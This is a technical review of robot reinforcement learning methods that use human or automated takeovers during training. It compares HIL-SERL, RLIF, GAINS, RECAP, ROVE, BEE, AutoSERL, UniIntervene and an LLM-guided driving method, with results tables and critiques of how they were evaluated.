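The reward for success is worth less the later it arrives. In the memory-card task, the discount factor γ is 0.97 per step. If success earns a reward of 1, finishing in 8.3 seconds, or 83 steps, is worth 0.97⁸³ ≈ 0.08 at the start. Finishing in 4.8 seconds is worth 0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23. Discounting therefore strongly favours quicker movements, even if nobody has demonstrated them.

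Imitation provides no such incentive, because its loss penalises any departure from the person's action, whether the movement is faster or clumsier. An imitation policy might still finish a little sooner than its teacher, perhaps by smoothing out hesitations.

Luo, Xu and colleagues' published times compare their robots with imitation policies, not with the operators, although they call the robots' speed superhuman. Two later papers on related methods do compare robots with people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, trained robots to pick up a spoon and to insert a USB plug, and on both tasks the robots became faster than the average of 20 human demonstrations. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, report an attempt in which a robot routed a cable in 57 steps, while the fastest of 20 demonstrations took 61. They selected that attempt for analysis, so it shows what the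 robot could do, not its usual speed.

### Twelve tasks

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of twelve tasks. The table gives the training time and the results of imitation.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
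| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Mounting a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
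| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | n/a | n/a |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

For the first ten tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger. It had as many demonstrations and training episodes as HIL-SERL, and the operators aimed for a similar number of takeovers per episode. For Jenga and flipping, where a person can hardly correct the movement in time, the researchers used behaviour cloning with 50 and 200 demonstrations. On average, imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials and took 1.8 times as long as HIL-SERL.

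A hundred successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, but a policy that fails 3% of the time would still produce such a run about one time in 20. Luo, Xu and colleagues also typically varied starting positions by only a few centimetres, and they did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

In tests on three of the tasks, the robot never succeeded when trained with neither demonstrations nor corrections. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, its success rate was 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, but 100% on flipping. Corrections therefore seem essential when the robot must keep adjusting its movement during contact, but unnecessary for a quick motion that a person can demonstrate in full.

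### The operators and their hours

Luo, Xu and colleagues do not describe the operators. According to their statement of contributions, three of the four authors ran experiments, so the operators were probably the researchers who built the system. They needed to know the interface and the learning method, but nothing suggests they were skilled assembly workers.

The researchers measured takeovers as the share of each episode's steps under human control, averaged over 20 episodes. With HIL-SERL, this share fell to zero by the end of training and individual corrections became shorter, but with HG-DAgger the share did not fall consistently. The paper gives no total for human steps, so the operators' total steering time is unknown.

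In five of the twelve tasks, the operator also had to put the objects back by hand after each attempt. For Jenga, the operator judged every attempt too, in place of the success classifier. That run had 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, or about 500 attempts to judge and reset. The memory-card robot's 32,000 steps amount to 53 minutes of movement in a 90-minute session, and resets, pauses and computing filled the rest. Training times for the twelve skills add up to nearly 24 hours, and a new task would need its own session.

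### When the correction itself is poor

HIL-SERL can improve on human actions, but it still gives them a special role in training. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a method that relies mainly on *when* a person takes over. They argue that a mistake is often easier to notice than to correct well, as when a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision.

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. Value updates spread the penalty to earlier steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, an action that reliably leads to the penalised step 20 steps later has a value of about −0.54. The policy learns to avoid actions that lead to takeovers, even if the person's correction was clumsy. RLIF uses no task reward, and it treats the corrections as ordinary experience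 rather than as actions to copy.

To test this in simulation, Luo, Dong and colleagues used programs in place of people. Each program had one policy for correcting the robot and a separate value function for deciding when to step in. If the program's action had a sufficiently higher value than the robot's, the program took over with a high probability, such as 95%. A program could therefore be good at deciding when to intervene but bad at correcting the robot. Luo, Dong and colleagues report that RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best variants of DAgger, with a larger advantage when the corrections were worse. They also tested it on a real insertion task with a human operator.

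However, a penalty for takeovers does not specify the task. When Zhang and colleagues ran RLIF in its original form on a simulated cabinet-opening task, it performed similarly to a version that also had a success reward for about 3,000 steps, then rapidly got worse. They explain that the robot was mainly learning to avoid takeovers. HACO's car had likewise stayed at its starting point when each takeover carried a flat penalty. For assembly tasks, the few minutes needed to train a success classifier seem worthwhile.

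### When people step in at different times

RLIF also depends on the timing of takeovers being informative. To check how consistent that timing is, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of failures in 52 robot tasks and had two operators watch each video five times, marking when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. At ten actions a second, RLIF could therefore penalise steps more than 30 actions apart for the same failure.

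Two people are a small sample, and watching a video differs from supervising a robot that might break something. But a person who watches the same failure again should find it easy to choose a similar takeover time, so the result is a problem for methods that treat those times as exact.

GAINS, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps RLIF's penalty and adds a reward of 10 for success. Its value networks predict a range of possible outcomes instead of a single average. To counter overestimation, it discards the highest predictions when calculating training targets. It then samples several actions and picks the one whose worse predicted outcomes are best.

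Suppose one action leads to −1 half the time and 10 the other half, while another always leads to 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5. If GAINS scores each action by only the lower half of its outcomes, the first scores −1 and the second scores 4, so it chooses the second. It therefore tends to avoid actions that sometimes provoke a takeover.

On a simulated task of pushing three boxes into place, GAINS reached 94% success. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat RLIF, to which they had also given a success reward, by 44% and HIL-SERL by 67%, probably meaning percentage points. On the two real tasks, its success rate, measured over only the latest ten training episodes, exceeded 90% within 35 to 60 minutes.

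These results don't show that GAINS does better because it handles inconsistent operators. The researchers never compared steady operators with erratic ones, and predicting a range of outcomes may help for other reasons. In the simulated tasks, people decided when to intervene, but trained policies supplied the corrections. For the two tasks where GAINS clearly led, those policies had been trained with GAINS. Every method received the same kind of help, but the corrections may have suited GAINS best.

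### When corrections only avoid danger

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each takeover as a comparison between the person's action and the one the policy had proposed. The policy still learns from a success reward, but an additional loss moves it toward the person's action and away from the rejected one:

loss = β(s) × (distance to human action − distance to rejected action)

A separate network, the *gate*, sets the strength β(s) for each state. On takeover steps, it learns to match

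σ(Q(s, human action) − Q(s, current policy action))

If the human action has an estimated value of 0.8 and the policy's action 0.3, the target is σ(0.5) = 0.62. Once the policy's action is equally good, the target falls to 0.5, whereas Hug-DRL's adaptive weight, which uses the same comparison, falls to zero. Because success earns a reward of only 1, the gap between two accurate values can hardly exceed 1 in either direction, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The gate therefore adjusts people's influence at the states where they took over but never comes close to removing it.

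The most useful experiment tested deliberately coarse corrections on a robot that had to grasp a sandbag and move it. Normally the operator steered the arm back near a good path, but in a second version they only moved it away from danger, without advancing the task. With these coarse corrections, the success rate fell from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% for SiLRI, a 2025 method that imitates corrections more or less strongly depending on how uncertain they are. OHP-RL lost less, but both drops are direct evidence that the quality of corrections affects how well the finished robot performs.

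### Why later teams could not match HIL-SERL's results

The table shows how often the finished policies succeeded without human help. Mo and colleagues ran the first three tasks and Luo, Wang and colleagues ran the last five, both using HIL-SERL as a baseline for their own methods.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | The team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
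| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into position | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10% | 95% |
| Picking up and inserting a mains plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cable branches | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

ReF-HIL, which produced the last five results in the right-hand column, makes fuller use of successful human attempts. It first learns a reference policy from them and estimates the value of the reference actions. If the main value estimate for a reference action falls below this first estimate, training raises it. Training also lowers the values of up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover, relative to the reference. A "fence" then marks out the actions that resemble what people have done. Inside it,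 the policy can move towards higher-value actions without a penalty for differing from the person, while actions outside it lose more value the further they are from the reference.

That freedom seems to help. On the cable task, ReF-HIL reached 90% success after about 70 minutes, while a version that also had to stay close to the reference inside the fence reached 45%. Each figure comes from one training run. On the gear task, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100%. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that such a constraint can limit a policy's performance when human corrections are inconsistent.

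HIL-SERL's poor results on these five tasks are harder to explain. It lost to imitation on all five, after beating it on every task in the original tests, yet the new tasks do not look much more difficult. Picking up and inserting a mains plug resembles the USB task, on which HIL-SERL had reached 100%. HG-DAgger also did well on the T-shaped block and the bottle cap, so the same 20 demonstrations plus corrections were enough to teach those skills.

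Training time could explain part of the gap. ReF-HIL needed 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success, but Luo, Wang and colleagues do not state in their text how long they trained the other methods. If those runs lasted about an hour, they were shorter than the original USB run, whose 50,000 steps amount to 83 minutes of movement. But HIL-SERL had originally learned to fit a solid-state drive with 35 minutes of movement, so a short run alone is a poor explanation for the 1.7% success rate on the bottle cap.

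The differences in equipment could matter more. Luo, Wang and colleagues used a UR5e arm with a different type of controller. They list speed, force and gripper readings among the policy's inputs, but not the gripper's position, which the original system used in every task. All the methods in the rerun had the same inputs, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but it did not recreate the original HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL's settings may also have needed more tuning for the new robot.

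The operators are another possible cause, but Luo, Wang and colleagues do not describe them either. The operators were probably not clumsy in general, because HG-DAgger copies people directly and still reached 86.7% on the block. The way they corrected the robot is a more likely cause. ReF-HIL lets the operator either make a brief correction or continue until the task is finished, and its value training is designed to handle both. HIL-SERL's inventors warn against often continuing until the task is finished, but Luo, Wang and colleagues do not report whether the operators did this when training HIL-SERL.

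Mo and colleagues' results suggest a smaller but still serious problem. HIL-SERL nearly matched the best methods on the bell and beat HG-DAgger on all three tasks, but it reached only 36% with the ball and 16% with the sandbag. Both teams were promoting a competing method, and people who build a system usually know best how to run it. HIL-SERL's own developers probably had the same advantage when they got the original 100% results. None of these teams had newcomers and experienced operators train HIL-SERL on the same task, so it remains unknown how much practice a new operator would need.

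## Correcting a general-purpose robot policy: π*0.6

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy from scratch for each task, whereas a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is one large network that can attempt many tasks. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso", and outputs a short sequence of movements. Engineers start with a model that has learned from images and text on the web, then train it to imitate recordings of people controlling robots. π\*0.6, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, also learns from its own attempts and from operators' takeovers.

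### Sirius: weighting what the robot recorded

Sirius, an earlier system described in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), used human takeovers to improve robots while they worked. An operator watched a robot arm and took over with a SpaceMouse when the arm was about to fail. The person and robot together always finished the task, and the recordings trained the next version of the policy.

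Sirius trains a policy by imitation but gives some recorded steps more weight than others. The weight of each kind of step is its intended share of training divided by its actual share of the data. The data shares below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of step | Share of data | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Last 15 robot actions before a takeover | 10% | 0% | 0 |
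| Other robot actions | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

Fifteen actions last about 2 seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. The policy therefore doesn't learn to copy the mistakes that led to a takeover.

Each policy started with 30 to 80 demonstrations, and three rounds of takeovers roughly doubled the amount of human data. Liu and colleagues report that Sirius beat IWR, the older takeover-weighting method, by 8% on two simulated tasks and 27% on two real ones. The results on the real tasks come from one training run per method and 32 trials. Takeovers became less frequent, but the operator still had to watch constantly. *ARMADA* (2025) later reported that the takeover rate fell by 8.8 percentage points with Sirius and by 23.3 with a newer system that detects failures automatically.

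Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Sirius's recordings, but it did worse than their weighting scheme. It struggled to learn useful values from data in which every attempt ended in success, because a person had rescued the robot whenever necessary. Physical Intelligence's method, by contrast, keeps failed attempts in its data.

### How RECAP learns from good and bad attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call their method RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). It uses demonstrations, autonomous attempts and attempts in which an operator makes corrections:

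1. The VLA and a separate value function train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and robots.
2. The VLA trains further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
3. The robot attempts the task. An expert operator watches some attempts and takes over when the robot makes a mistake. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. The value function trains on all the data for the task, and the VLA then trains on the same data with labels derived from the value function. Steps 3 and 4 can repeat.

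The reward is −1 for every step until the task ends, then 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. During a successful attempt, the value of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The value function learns to predict this value from camera images and the instruction. Unlike the Q-values used by HIL-SERL, its score depends only on the situation and not on a particular next action.

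The *advantage* measures whether the robot did better than expected over the next 50 steps, or one second:

advantage = reward over 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the robot is holding the espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket for ground coffee, and the predicted value is −600. In one attempt, it lines up the portafilter well and the value a second later is −520. The advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = 30, so the robot gained 30 steps on the prediction. In another attempt, the portafilter slips and the value is −580, giving an advantage of −30. With a threshold of 10, RECAP labels the first action "positive" and the second "negative". (The real system scales values to between −1 and 0, but the comparison works in the same way.)

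During training, the VLA receives the label as part of its text input and learns which movements go with each label. When the robot is working, the software always sets the label to "positive". This lets the VLA learn from bad attempts without repeating them.

For example, suppose the robot grasps the portafilter straight in 20% of its attempts and at an angle in 80%. The label is positive for 75% of the straight grasps and 25% of the angled ones. Straight grasps then make up 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) = 43% of the positive examples, so asking for a positive action raises their frequency from 20% to 43%. Another round of practice can raise it further. But if the robot and its operators have never tried a straight grasp, relabelling the data can't produce one. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP relies mostly on the policy's randomness and the operators' takeovers for exploration.

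The researchers usually set the threshold for labelling actions as positive so that about 40% of the data from new attempts qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they raised it so that only about 10% did. Human actions during takeovers were always labelled positive, whatever the value function predicted.

### Attempts, corrections and results

The main measure is *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares each final policy with the one trained only on demonstrations.

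| Task and time limit | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry, 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
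| Assembling and stacking boxes, 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, with about 90% success at folding and labelling |

The laundry task included 11 kinds of item, but the researchers measured performance only on button-up shirts, one of the hardest. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. An appendix describes the 600 autonomous box attempts as demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of that practice was autonomous.

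Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), claims that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. This is hard to reconcile with the paper. If failures about halved and the final success rate was above 90%, the robot must already have succeeded about 80% of the time.

The paper reports that a robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break, while the announcement describes a run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Another robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home over more than two hours, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. The company doesn't report how many attempts failed during these runs, or whether anyone stood by to help.

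Physical Intelligence ran all the tests itself. Its operators helped collect the training data and carry out the evaluations, and human raters judged whether each attempt succeeded. Amin and colleagues published a conference version of the paper in July 2026, but publication doesn't replace a test by an outside team on that team's robots.

### Corrections versus practice

The T-shirt and shorts experiment is the clearest test of practice without corrections. The robot was already close to its maximum success rate after learning from demonstrations, so practice mainly made it faster. The researchers left out corrections because the robot was approaching the speed of the person who had recorded the demonstrations, which made it hard to correct.

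For the other tasks in the table, the researchers never trained the same policy with and without corrections, so nobody can tell how much the corrections contributed. In a further experiment, the robot had to fold one shirt with its collar facing up, and its success rate reached 97% after two rounds. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 correction attempts for the same experiment, so it may not isolate the effect of corrections either.

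Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes and practice to improve speed and fine details. That division makes sense because a takeover can show the robot an action it would never have tried. RECAP labels every correction as good, although Amin and colleagues admit that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections.

Besides correcting the robot, people marked the outcomes and reset the scene after attempts. If each of the 429 espresso attempts with corrections had lasted 200 seconds, an operator would have watched for about 24 hours. Amin and colleagues do not report the actual hours or the number of operators. This work was in addition to the very large collection of demonstrations used in the first stage.

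### Newer models from Physical Intelligence

The company has since tried to make this specialised training faster. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the movements the VLA proposes. People still take over from the robot and mark success or failure. On a difficult screw-insertion task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. The method generally needed a few minutes to a few hours of practice.

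A newer general model, π0.7, may reduce the need to train for each task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on demonstrations, failures and attempts by robots already trained with reinforcement learning. People marked mistakes and rated the quality of attempts from 1 to 5, and users can then ask the model for fast, high-quality work. The researchers claim that, without further training, it matches specialised models on tasks such as making espresso. However, it benefits from the labour that went into those models, since their attempts are part of its training data.

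π0.7 also lets a person coach the robot in words. To get it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, someone gave it one instruction at a time, and those instructions can then train the model to choose the steps itself. This requires knowing how to do the task, but not how to control a robot arm.

Data from working robots may also reduce the need for takeovers. Physical Intelligence reported in February 2026 that adding data from a partner, Weave, to the initial training of π0.6 halved the number of takeovers per load of laundry. The company lists no direct successor to π\*0.6 trained with RECAP among its 2026 releases.

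### ROVE: when the operator struggles too

Taking over a humanoid robot is much harder than taking over an arm. In *ROVE* (2026), a study led by XPENG Robotics, one person watches the robot and pauses it when a failure seems likely. A second person, wearing a virtual reality headset and motion-capture equipment, copies the robot's pose as closely as possible. The first person then gives the second control of the robot's body and hands, which together have 50 controllable dimensions.

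Even skilled operators often hesitated, pulled the robot's hands back or needed time to adjust when they took over. They couldn't feel what the robot touched, and its joints didn't move exactly like their own. Training a policy to copy these takeovers with HG-DAgger made it hesitant too, and it did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

ROVE therefore separates the operator's adjustment period from the recovery that follows. It places a penalty of −500 at the end of the adjustment period, so the value function learns to rate the preceding steps poorly. It also bases its estimates mainly on the better outcomes seen from similar situations. The loss for each estimate is

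weight × (observed value − predicted value)²

where the weight is τ if the observed value is higher than the prediction and 1 − τ if it is lower. Suppose a situation leads equally often to values of −100 and −500. An ordinary average predicts −300. With τ = 0.9, chosen here for illustration, the best prediction is −140. A clumsy recovery then counts as worse than expected, even if it beats the average.

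Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. On average, it did better than RECAP. The two methods differ in how they estimate values and label corrections, so the comparison doesn't show how much of ROVE's advantage came from handling poor takeovers. ROVE's value function was also trained on videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, which they could record without learning to control a robot.

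### BEE: trusting part of a correction

Some parts of a correction are more precise than others. An operator plugging in a charger, for example, may turn one joint to almost the same angle every time but vary another without affecting the result. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a project by the robotics company AgiBot and South China University of Technology, uses this variation to determine how closely the policy should follow each part of a correction.

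BEE builds on RL Token. It trains a model to predict how an operator would correct the VLA's proposed movement and how much that correction would vary in each dimension. The policy tries to maximise its expected reward while limiting

average over dimensions of (policy action − predicted correction)² / variance

Suppose corrections to one joint typically vary by 1 degree and corrections to another by 5 degrees. If the policy differs from the predicted correction by 2 degrees at each joint, the first joint adds 4 to the average and the second adds 0.16. The policy therefore has to follow the operator closely at the first joint but can experiment at the second.

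The table shows success rates. The learning methods all received the same amount of online training data. DSRL, another reinforcement learning method, uses no takeovers. Only the bowl-placing task is simulated.

| Task | VLA before practice | DSRL | RL Token | BEE | Takeover rate, RL Token | Takeover rate, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 93% | 58% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
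| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13% | 22% | 85% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 32% | 73% | 90% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl | 28% | 30% | 77% | 90% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

Takeovers appear most useful when the VLA starts out poorly. DSRL barely helped on the last three tasks, although it also differs from the other methods in how it learns. On the charger task, where the VLA already succeeded 90% of the time, RL Token made performance worse at first but reached 97% after about three times as much online data, so BEE's advantage there may be mainly speed.

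BEE treats consistency as a sign of reliability, but an operator can be consistently wrong. If someone always tilts the charger too far, the method will hold the policy close to that mistake. Using several operators with different habits might reveal such errors, but their differences could also make good corrections look unreliable.

### What operators need to learn

Taking over from a robot requires different skills from demonstrating a task, because the operator chooses where a demonstration starts but has to begin a takeover in the middle of the robot's mistake. Operators of humanoids should therefore practise taking control from awkward poses, as well as completing tasks from the start. They also need to know when to step in, although for XPENG's robot a second person makes that decision.

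It is unclear how long this training should take. Liu and colleagues used one operator per task and warn that their results may reflect that person's skill. Amin and colleagues describe their operators only as experts, and neither team compared its operators with beginners. ROVE and BEE make imperfect corrections more useful, but both still rely on people who can rescue the robot when it fails.

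## Programs that replace the person supervising a robot or car

Making each correction more useful shortens a training run, but somebody still has to watch it. If ten robots practise for two hours each, people must supervise them for twenty hours in total, even if nobody touches the controls for most of that time. Every extra robot needs another person to watch it, whereas copying a program that does the watching costs almost nothing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, add that operators' fatigue limits how long a run can last.

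Several groups have therefore tried to write programs that do the supervisor's job, which includes spotting trouble, steering out of it, preventing accidents, resetting the scene and judging whether an attempt worked. Most of the studies count only the steps during which a person steers, so someone may still have to watch for just as long even when that number drops sharply.

### AutoSERL: corrections from one recording

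AutoSERL, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, needs one demonstration per task. It builds on SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL that had no takeovers. After recording the demonstration, a person marks two points on its path: a safe point to return to, and a later point where the object in the robot's hand is in stable contact with its target. Three rules then replace the operator's steering:

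1. A window slides forward along the recorded path, one step at a time. If the hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the software moves it to within 5 mm of that point. It skips the correction if the point lies behind the arm on the path.
2. If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps between the two marked points, the software treats it as stuck. It moves the arm back to the safe point and replays the recording up to the moment of contact.
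3. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than 10 interventions in an attempt, the software turns off all corrections for the rest of training.

The corrections go into both of the learner's buffers, as an operator's corrections do in HIL-SERL. Liu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with two real robot arms. The table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL took to reach 50 successes in 50 tests. HIL-SERL had an operator and 20 demonstrations per task. The last column gives SERL's success rate after the same training time as AutoSERL, also with 20 demonstrations per task.

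| Task | AutoSERL, minutes | HIL-SERL, minutes | SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 40% |
| Inserting a mains plug | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0% |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 12% |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0% |
| Opening a drawer with a hook | 45 | 45 | 0% |

HIL-SERL reached 100% success in these tests, unlike in the reruns by Mo and colleagues and by Luo, Wang and colleagues. But the starting positions and targets never changed, which makes the tasks much easier. A robot might succeed under these conditions by replaying the recorded demonstration, and none of the baselines does that. The learned policy inserted the mains plug in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the deliberately inefficient demonstration. AutoSERL also learned better than SERL in a further test that varied the plug's starting position by up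 to 3 cm in each direction.

The rules also have to work together. Without the second rule, AutoSERL did worse than SERL on the two insertion tasks, because the sliding window could pull the arm into positions where it jammed. When the corrections stayed on throughout training, the drawer policy peaked after about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Liu and colleagues think it came to rely on the corrections, much as HACO's car did on human intervention.

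AutoSERL still relied on people during training to mark which attempts had succeeded, and these labels determined the robot's reward. The method also assumes that the robot already holds one object and has to bring it to one target. A single recording contains little information about how to recover from a dropped object or a missed grasp.

### UniIntervene: taking over when progress stalls

A robot can waste hours without doing anything dangerous. It may hover beside a slot or push a part against the wrong edge until a person steps in. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, consider this unproductive exploration the main human cost of methods such as HIL-SERL. Their program, developed at Nanyang Technological University, detects stalled progress and steers the robot toward a situation that led to success before:

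1. A vision-language model receives the camera image, the instruction and the policy's proposed movement. It predicts a compressed description of the next image and estimates that situation's value, on a scale where 0 is the start of the task and 1 is success.
2. A second part of the network looks at the last eight changes in value and predicts a risk score. If the score reaches zero, the program takes over.
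3. The program searches a memory of past attempts for the situation most similar to the current one. Each entry also contains a later, higher-value state from the same attempt, which becomes the goal.
4. A recovery policy, trained by imitation on such segments, produces a short series of movements toward the goal.
5. A person takes over if the robot enters a dangerous or unfamiliar situation that the program can't handle.

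The risk score compares recent progress with an expected gain of 0.005 per step:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − gain in value i steps ago), for i = 0 to 7

Suppose the current value, V, is 0.4 and has not changed for eight steps. The weighted shortfall is 0.028, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.028 = 0.017 and the program takes over. If the value had instead risen by 0.01 on each of seven steps and then dropped by 0.01, the risk would be −0.005. The policy would keep control, because a brief setback is normal when a robot adjusts its grip.

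On five real tasks, including inserting a memory card and folding a towel, people controlled 14.6% of training steps with UniIntervene and 34.3% with HIL-SERL alone. The share was lower with UniIntervene on every task. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, a relative gain that the paper's abstract reports as an 8.6% improvement. With 20 tests per task, this seven-point gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17).

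Deng and colleagues also tested a program that predicts failures instead of tracking progress. It cut human control to 24.6%, but average success fell to 77%. They attribute its weakness partly to failures that are hard to see. For example, a memory card looks almost the same whether or not it has clicked into place.

The 14.6% covers only the new training runs, not the human work that went into the earlier successes, failures and takeovers from which the program learned to estimate value and recover. A company would have to collect such data for each new kind of task, unless the recovery skills transfer, which the experiments did not test.

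### UniIntervene++: learning how much help to give

A program that learned to intervene from old recordings may misjudge a policy that has since improved. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, therefore train the supervisor and the policy at the same time. Their supervisor repeatedly chooses which of three controllers should run next:

- the policy that the robot is learning
- a controller that steers the arm back toward a successful demonstration
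- a "CodePolicy", which estimates where the objects are and combines ready-made actions such as moving, gripping and holding according to the structure of the task

The supervisor learns a Q-value for each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for using either form of help and for running any controller too long. At first, the helpers are far better than the policy, so the supervisor could keep choosing them and never update its estimate of the policy as the policy improves. To prevent this, the software regularly makes the policy work alone for a set number of steps. These periods get longer if the policy keeps up with the demonstration several times in a row.

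The researchers, from the same university group as UniIntervene, compared four methods on five real tasks. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The longest run, which taught a robot to transfer a ring, had 82,000 steps and took 131 minutes. People controlled 0.3% of those steps, or about 24 seconds. They mostly stepped in early, when the untrained policy entered unsafe states. The 24 seconds do not include the time someone had to spend watching, ready to step in.

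AutoSERL's weaker results show how much its original tests had simplified the job. In one attempt at the ring task, the gripper closed without grasping the ring. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the recorded path, and the robot continued with an empty gripper. The CodePolicy could reopen the gripper and try again.

That ability seems to account for much of UniIntervene++'s success. The robot never transferred the ring or folded the towel without the CodePolicy, and it succeeded in about half its attempts without the path correction. Replacing the learned supervisor with random choices at fixed probabilities reduced success only from 88% to 75% on the ring and from 85% to 80% on the towel. Much of the teaching therefore came from a controller into which an engineer had built the structure of the task. The 0.8% of steps under human control excludes that engineering, so it is a poor measure of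 the total labour.

The size of the saving also depends on the operator used for comparison. For wiping a whiteboard, the group measured 30.5% human control with HIL-SERL in the first paper and 63.1% in the second, compared with 10.9% with UniIntervene in both. The tasks may have differed in detail, but the gap between the HIL-SERL figures suggests that some operators or experimental set-ups involve far more steering than others.

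### A language model as the driving teacher

A language model can teach a simulated car. Pang, Wang and Li (2024) used one in *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* because they considered the labour cost of human guidance prohibitive. Their system, LGDRL, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to teach a car to drive on a four-lane motorway. The car starts in the left lane and has 20 seconds to reach a point 500 metres ahead in the right lane, among 30 other vehicles.

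The simulator supplies the vehicles' positions and speeds, and a program turns them into a written description. GPT-4o reasons through the situation and picks one of five actions: change lane to the left or right, accelerate, slow down or carry on. This guidance reaches the policy in two ways:

- In randomly chosen training episodes, GPT-4o's action replaces the policy's whenever a formula predicts that the policy's action would bring the car too close to a collision.
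- The learning algorithm limits how far the policy's choices may differ from GPT-4o's. If the difference exceeds the limit, a penalty grows and pulls the policy closer. If the difference is smaller, the penalty shrinks and the ordinary driving reward matters more.

After training, the policy drove without GPT-4o and succeeded in 90% of 50 tests. The same kind of learner trained without a teacher succeeded in 8%. Two other methods of learning from GPT-4o's live guidance succeeded in 38% and 58%, so the learning algorithm mattered as well as the teacher.

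The trained car crashed in the other 10% of tests, or five of 50 drives. That is a poor safety record even for a simulation, and with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Pang and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o with a human teacher, so the experiment can't show that the language model teaches as well as a person. They also tested only one manoeuvre, with perfect information about the surrounding traffic.

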